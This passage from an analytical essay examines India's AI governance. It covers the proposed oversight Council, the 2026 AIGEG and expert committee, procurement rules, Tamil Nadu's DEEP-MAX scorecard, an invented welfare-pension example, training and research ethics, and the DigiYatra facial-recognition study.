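Before NITI Aayog proposed the Council, it had disagreed with MeitY over the national AI programme, for which both had requested funding. NITI Aayog planned research centres and a cloud computing platform, while MeitY planned a national AI portal and applications in health and education. MeitY officials complained at a meeting of ministries that the plans overlapped and asked the finance ministry to intervene, according to Inc42's *Govt Appoints New Committee To Resolve NITI, MeitY's Conflict Over AI Mission*. A senior NITI Aayog official denied any differences.

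The government appointed a four-member committee, led by its principal scientific adviser, K. VijayRaghavan, that included the heads of both organisations. The committee gave MeitY the lead in September 2020. The Observer Research Foundation considers the confusion a core reason for the delay to the national programme, which was still waiting for cabinet approval when the Foundation wrote.

NITI Aayog thus published both versions of its proposal after MeitY had taken over the lead. There appears to be no public record that the government created the Council. There is also no evidence on record that the rivalry was the reason, and the lack of a sponsor, a budget and a date could also explain this. In 2025 the guidelines committee still cited "the absence of a nodal regulator for emerging technologies" as a reason for agencies to coordinate.

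### The bodies that exist

The guidelines committee recommended a high-level group to coordinate AI policy, a committee of experts to support it, and proper resources for the existing AI Safety Institute. On 13 April 2026, MeitY created the first two by executive order as the AI Governance and Economic Group and the Technology and Policy Expert Committee. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* explains that the "Economic" in the Group's name reflects a second source, the government's *Economic Survey*, which had called for an authority to align AI use with labour market conditions.

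The minister for electronics and IT chairs the Group and his junior minister is vice-chair, according to MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026). NITI Aayog, which designed the Council, has one of the ten seats, held by its chief executive. The other seven members are the principal scientific adviser, the chief economic adviser, a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat, and the top civil servants for telecommunications, economic affairs, science and technology, and MeitY.

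MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) lists the Expert Committee's six members. MeitY's top civil servant chairs the committee. The other members are Balaraman Ravindran; Rajat Moona, director of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar; and representatives of three industry bodies.

| Feature | The Council, as proposed in 2021 | Nearest equivalent in 2026 |
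|---|---|---|
| Independence | Independent of the ministries | None; MeitY's minister chairs the Group and its top civil servant chairs the Expert Committee |
| Field | All digital technology | AI only |
| Members | Ten kinds, including civil society, law and social science | Ministers and officials in the Group; one official, two academics and three industry bodies in the Expert Committee |
| Sorting uses of AI | Identifies high-risk uses with regulators | The Group sorts uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer" |
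| Regulators | Advises them and looks for inconsistencies | The Group coordinates policy across them and can issue guidelines on companies' compliance with the law |
| States | Guidelines for state committees | Not in either body's terms of reference |
| Updating the principles | Implied | Not in either body's terms of reference |
| Standards | Identifies suitable ones with standards agencies | The AI Safety Institute develops drafts |
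| India's view abroad | Research that may inform global debate | The Group sets India's position, and the Expert Committee advises on diplomacy |

Unlike the Council's members, the Group's members can act on their own conclusions. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that, within weeks of the Group's creation, officials expected it to push for a single legal framework for AI companies, including the developers of language models. But the Group has to promote AI as well as study its risks, and its members run some of the departments that might use AI. An independent council could have criticised a ministry's system more freely.

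The Group's three categories measure readiness, meaning whether the data, skills and legal framework exist and whether the labour market can adjust. They do not replace the missing risk scale. A face-recognition system with good data, trained staff and a legal basis could qualify for "deploy" even if most of its errors affected one community. The "defer" category at least gives officials a way to hold a use back, which the 2021 procedure lacked.

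The Expert Committee reserves no seat for a lawyer, a social scientist or a civil society group, the same weakness that the Observer Research Foundation found in the committees of 2018. Industry bodies hold half the seats. MeitY's top civil servant also belongs to the Group that the committee advises.

Public criticism has focused on the absence of sectoral regulators from the Group. The IAPP column lists the telecoms and competition authorities, the Data Protection Board, the Reserve Bank and SEBI among those left out, and reports that this has raised questions about how comprehensive the arrangement is. IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group AIGEG* gives the government's position that regulators keep their roles in their own fields. There is a case for this, since a regulator sitting under a minister might find it harder to act against the government's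 wishes. But the Group's first task is to coordinate policy across these regulators, and without them it may learn late that a policy conflicts with their rules. Observer status would let them give their views without sharing responsibility for the Group's decisions.

The AI Safety Institute does work that Satish and Syal did not plan for the Council. It is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme to expand computing power, data and skills. The Institute's tasks include research and safety testing as well as drafting standards. The Council could have recommended a benchmark, but others would have had to run the test. The Institute has no enforcement role under the guidelines, so a regulator would have to act on a bad test result.

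## Government purchasing, training, companies and research

Neither NITI Aayog nor the proposed Council could give orders to companies, but the government is one of their customers. Satish and Syal observe that the government developed most of the AI systems it uses together with private firms. They want it to require responsible practices from its suppliers, so that firms competing for public contracts have a reason to adopt them. The same requirement could apply to firms that want support under "Moonshot Challenges", which the 2018 strategy had proposed as a way of steering AI innovation.

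Government purchasing is the paper's most practical way to influence companies, because a contract needs no new law. A department can write a requirement into its next tender and pay less if the seller falls short, much as the National Health Authority tied part of its fraud-detection vendor's pay to results. But purchasing terms don't affect a company that sells only to private banks or employers. Officials must also check what they bought, and they may be reluctant to find fault with a system they chose. The government still looks for outside developers. For example, MeitY's National e-Governance Division sought partner agencies to design, develop and deploy AI for it (NeGD, 2025).

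### What a tender should contain

Satish and Syal think public purchasing in India suffers from inefficient monitoring and limited accountability and awareness. They propose model documents for AI because these had made purchasing much easier in infrastructure. In the draft, NITI Aayog suggested that a model tender include a risk assessment, good practice for each stage of a system's life, and terms on responsibility, liability and intellectual property. The final paper keeps the model documents but specifies only one of these terms, liability for using AI in ways that violate the principles.

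It also calls for indicators of a system's trustworthiness and a way to measure each one. The liability clause would be hard to use without such indicators. A court can decide whether a system exceeded an agreed error rate, but it would struggle to decide whether the system promoted "positive human values", one of the seven principles. Satish and Syal do not propose any indicators.

India does not appear to have since adopted a central rule that makes responsible AI practices a condition of purchase. In May 2026 the government's NeGD invited bids for an AI system to help officials draft, review and validate procurement documents, and five firms passed the initial scrutiny, according to Free Press Journal's *Five firms shortlisted for govt AI procurement platform*. The system is also meant to suggest clauses, so it could add a standard liability clause to every AI tender if someone wrote one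 first.

### From ethics committees to expert advice

As a stronger safeguard for individual projects, NITI Aayog suggested in the draft that a department could set up an ethics committee to follow an AI system through purchase, development and operation. The committee would weigh the possible harm against the benefits, examine the plan for reducing the risks, and recommend whether to approve the system. It would also decide how much review the system needed, including any external audit. It would have to make sure that people could afford to challenge the system's decisions, that the organisation protected whistleblowers, and that a written record of every review existed.

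Satish and Syal replaced this with something closer to the expert advisory committees that the government forms for complex projects. Depending on the project, a department may set one up to see that the system follows the principles in design, development and operation. The final version still covers the system from design through operation and keeps the mix of technical, legal and social expertise. It drops the recommendation on approval, the decision on audits, the duties on complaints, whistleblowers and records, and the seat for a representative of the system's users.

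The reason was probably speed. Satish and Syal warn against more regulatory layers, and say purchasing should not "simply exist as a mechanism to issue clearances". Their concern about the approval step is fair, although the committee in the draft could only make recommendations. The draft also unfairly held the committee accountable for the system even if the department ignored its advice. But speed is a poor reason to drop the written record, which takes little effort to keep and would show an auditor or a judge what the department knew before it bought the system.

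The best-known comment on the committees concerns an earlier text, the working document of July 2020, which came out four months before the draft of Part 2. In *Comments on the Working Document*, written for the Centre for Internet and Society, Mohandas, Basu and Tandon called ethics committees "a good idea" but could not tell how these would fit in with existing regulation, or which level of government they would belong to. The November draft required one member to come from the organisation itself, which suggests that each buyer would have its own committee, but the committees' relation to the regulators remained unclear.

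Mohandas and colleagues also wanted contracts with private developers to state clearly who was liable, how often audits would take place and what they would cover. The contracts were also to include a warning that the developer might have to publish its source code if someone challenged the algorithm in court. Of these points, the final advice on purchasing covers only liability.

### Tamil Nadu's scorecard

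In their appendix, Satish and Syal reproduce a more concrete method from the Government of Tamil Nadu's *Tamil Nadu Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence Policy 2020* (2020). Under the policy, the state's departments, the bodies the state controls or funds, and its joint ventures must evaluate an AI system on DEEP-MAX, a scorecard with seven dimensions, before they buy it.

| Dimension | What the buyer asks |
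|---|---|
| Diversity | Did the training cover different races, genders, religions, languages, accents and so on? |
| Equity and fairness | Does the system treat everyone fairly? |
| Ethics | Does it preserve values such as dignity, respect and compassion? |
| Privacy and data protection | How well does it protect people's privacy, and does it have data protection built in? |
| Misuse protection | Do its features prevent or discourage misuse? |
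| Audit and transparency | How easily can someone audit its decisions? |
| Cross geography and society | Does it work well in different places and societies, especially disadvantaged ones? |

At first, a system scores 1 on each dimension if it meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The state planned to move to a scale from 0 to 10, based on standard test data. Buyers may ignore a dimension that does not matter for the intended use, such as diversity in an app that identifies crop pests. The policy suggests that they update the scores at least every six months, because a system that keeps learning can change. The state may reject or recall a system that scores too low. A committee under the chief secretary, the state's most senior civil servant, monitors compliance.

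The right of recall makes this a stronger instrument than anything in the national paper. The scores are much weaker. A fairness score of 1 does not show how many people the system treats unfairly, and it is hard to imagine test data that would measure compassion. No dimension covers plain accuracy, although the last comes close. The state also planned to keep the scores on a public blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, but this would not correct a score that was wrong from the start.

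It is unclear how far departments use the scorecard today. On its website, NeGD says Tamil Nadu evaluates systems with "DEEP-MAX-style scoring", but the order it cites concerns a different programme, the state's AI Mission (Government of Tamil Nadu, 2024).

### One purchase, from tender to complaint

In an invented example, a state wants software that checks applications for a widow's pension against other state records and flags applicants who seem ineligible. Of 100,000 applicants, 90,000 are eligible. A company offers software that catches 95% of the ineligible applicants and wrongly flags 2% of the eligible ones. It is right in 97.7% of cases, which looks excellent in a bid, but it would flag 1,800 eligible widows, about one in six of those flagged.

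A good model tender would therefore treat wrongful flags as a separate indicator. The department could measure them by having staff recheck a random sample of applications by hand. It would also have to compare districts and castes, because an average rate of 2% could hide a rate of 10% in one community. Tamil Nadu might give the software 0 for equity and could reject it.

Under the draft, an ethics committee could have advised against the purchase or asked for an outside audit. The committee would have included a representative of "the user community", but that person might have represented the clerks who use the system rather than the widows its mistakes would harm. Mohandas and colleagues had pointed out that a system's users are often not the people it affects. Under the final paper, the department may consult experts or go ahead without them.

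Suppose the software flags a widow because her surname is spelled differently in two databases, and a busy clerk refuses her application. The liability clause does not help her directly, since it settles only what the company owes the department. She needs someone who can look at her papers and reverse the decision. The committee proposed in the draft would have had to secure an accessible and affordable way to complain. Mohandas and colleagues had asked for complaint systems that work without digital tools, which would matter to an applicant with no smartphone. The final paper includes the principle of accountability and campaigns to tell people how to complain, but these are of little use to her if the department has no complaints office.

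Such cases are now on the central government's agenda. The 2025 guidelines call for an Indian risk assessment, and the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, says this is especially important where automated tools influence who gets welfare.

### Training and data

The clerk's mistake is partly a training problem. Satish and Syal suggest including AI in training for all branches and levels of government service, and give examples of what people in five roles should learn. The right-hand column applies these roles to the pension software.

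| Role | What they learn | In the pension case |
|---|---|---|
| Decision maker | How AI works, why ethics matters, good practice in purchasing | The minister or senior official who decides to automate the check |
| Procurer or influencer | How AI works, how to anticipate ethical problems, find solutions and explain them | The official who writes the tender |
| Implementing agency | Standards, tools for responsible AI, complaint procedures | The office that runs the software |
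| User | What this particular system can do, its limits, how to use it safely | The clerk |
| Affected person | Their rights, what the AI does and cannot do, how to complain | The widow |

The division is sensible because a clerk needs to know that different spellings cause errors in the software, but not how a neural network learns. But it is odd that good purchasing practice appears under the decision maker and not the procurer. Training also has limits that Satish and Syal do not discuss. A clerk who knows that the software makes mistakes may still follow it if overruling it means extra paperwork or trouble with a superior.

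Developers and testers also need good data. Satish and Syal want the government to make more Indian data available for machine learning, to deal with unreliable sources, missing entries and duplicates, and to transform the data to protect privacy before sharing them. Protecting privacy can conflict with testing for fairness. To find out whether the pension software rejects widows of one caste more often, a tester needs to know each applicant's caste, which a privacy measure might remove. The paper recommends balancing the two aims but does not suggest who should have access to such sensitive data, or under what conditions.

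Data access is where practice has moved closest to the paper. According to the Press Information Bureau, the IndiaAI Mission runs AIKosh, a national platform that brings together datasets and models from government and other sources. The bureau reports in another explainer that the National Statistics Office launched a test version of a connection between its statistics platform and AI tools in February 2026. The connection makes official statistics easier to search, but a fairness test would still require individual records.

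### What companies should do, and what they might have to do

Satish and Syal suggest self-assessment guides as well as internal ethics boards and external audits, and they encourage companies to consult lawyers, social scientists and representatives of the people a product may affect. Companies would face requirements only for high-risk uses, for sales to the government and possibly as a condition of Moonshot support. A company that makes a low-risk product for private customers without that support could therefore ignore all of these suggestions.

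Satish and Syal argue that responsible practice is good for business, because better privacy makes customers more willing to share data and a model that works for more groups of people can serve a larger market. In a survey by NASSCOM, the Indian software industry's association, 88% of respondents saw a need to address ethical concerns about AI in their risk management, but the survey result doesn't show how many had done so. The business case also fails when the people harmed are not the customers. For example, an employer who buys software to screen job applicants may never hear from the good candidates the software rejected.

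Businesses object mainly to the cost. Rules can be a barrier for start-ups, which lack the compliance departments of large firms. According to the paper, start-ups around the world have kept costs down with the measures it recommends: a named leader, staff training from open materials, and open tools. This is a good answer for the cheaper measures, but it does not cover an independent audit or collecting test data from many communities, and the paper gives no cost figures for either.

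NASSCOM, the industry association, said in its feedback on the draft that the market for qualified auditors of high-risk AI still had to develop and that the oversight body should help with this. It also proposed Germany's five-level risk system as a model, a more definite scale than the final paper contains. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, called for "robust regulation" of the private sector and restrictions on certain uses in *Ensuring that AI technology genuinely benefits the users*. The two groups had similar views on the need to grade risks.

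### Universities and research funding

Satish and Syal wanted ethics teaching to begin in the AI courses that Indian secondary schools were already introducing, and to continue in university degrees. They also wanted students to debate whether people should build certain technologies at all. Because few Indian institutions taught engineering alongside the humanities, the paper suggested guest lectures, cooperation between universities, and a shared course on the national online platforms SWAYAM and NPTEL. Mohandas and colleagues thought ethics alone was too narrow, and wanted students to learn about the Constitution, human rights and empirical research methods too.

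Ethics review in India is mostly limited to clinical and biomedical research. A project that collects a million photographs from the internet to train a face-recognition system involves no patients, so it could easily escape review. Satish and Syal recommend that existing review boards also cover AI research and add reviewers from the humanities and social sciences. Smaller institutions could bring in experts from other universities.

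The third measure has a precedent at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which in 2020 required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including ethical aspects and consequences for society. Researchers objected that AI's impact is complex and that nobody had a clear method for determining it. In 2021 the conference issued ethics guidelines and let reviewers flag papers for a separate ethics review.

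Satish and Syal recommend that the government watch how such schemes work, then consider requiring impact statements from everyone who applies for its AI research grants and fellowships. They also see a need for guidance on evaluating impact. Applicants would find the task even harder than the NeurIPS authors did, because they would not yet have results. The statement could still be useful if the funder asked more modest questions, such as whose data the project would use and who could misuse the findings. The draft was stricter in one respect, because NITI Aayog had suggested that public funding might depend on whether the applicant's institution had proper structures for responsible AI.

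### The trial at the airport

NITI Aayog chose facial recognition as the first test of its principles and mechanisms. This led to the 2022 paper, Part 3 of the series, and NITI Aayog published a new version in 2024 as *Adopting the Framework*. NITI Aayog funded the study and the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy carried it out; under a disclaimer, Vidhi alone is responsible for the findings. Vidhi had also contributed to the 2021 paper, so the test was not fully independent.

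The study examines DigiYatra, a civil aviation ministry programme that lets air passengers use facial recognition instead of showing documents. Passengers register through an app, which keeps their travel credential on their phone, and cameras at the airport verify their identity. This is a comparatively mild use of the technology because passengers choose to join, and those who do not can show their documents to a guard.

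Vidhi compared DigiYatra's written policy with each of the seven principles and found several gaps. The airport's system deletes face data 24 hours after departure, but the policy allows this setting to be changed for security reasons. The head of a family could consent on behalf of a spouse or other adult relatives. The planned complaints system covered airlines and travel agencies, so Vidhi recommended a proper procedure with a right of appeal. These findings show that the principles can help a reader find faults in a real policy. But Vidhi worked from documents and did not measure how often the cameras fail or which people they fail to recognise.

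The study, which applied the framework to a real system, also revives much of what the final version of Part 2 had dropped. Vidhi calls it "imperative" that facial recognition systems have ethics committees with enough autonomy to set guidelines. These committees would oversee each system's use, decide how people can complain, and publish an annual report. Vidhi's advice on purchasing is also more specific than Part 2's. It says a department should describe its problem instead of asking for a particular product, assess the risks before issuing the tender, and publish error rates for different groups of people.

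The Internet Freedom Foundation criticised the 2022 version for failing to address the threat from police use of facial recognition, as MediaNama reported. The criticism is justified, even though Vidhi makes general recommendations for other public systems. Its annex lists police systems in Punjab, Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu and Delhi. DigiYatra's main safeguards are consent and a manual alternative, but a person whose face the police compare with a list of suspects has neither.
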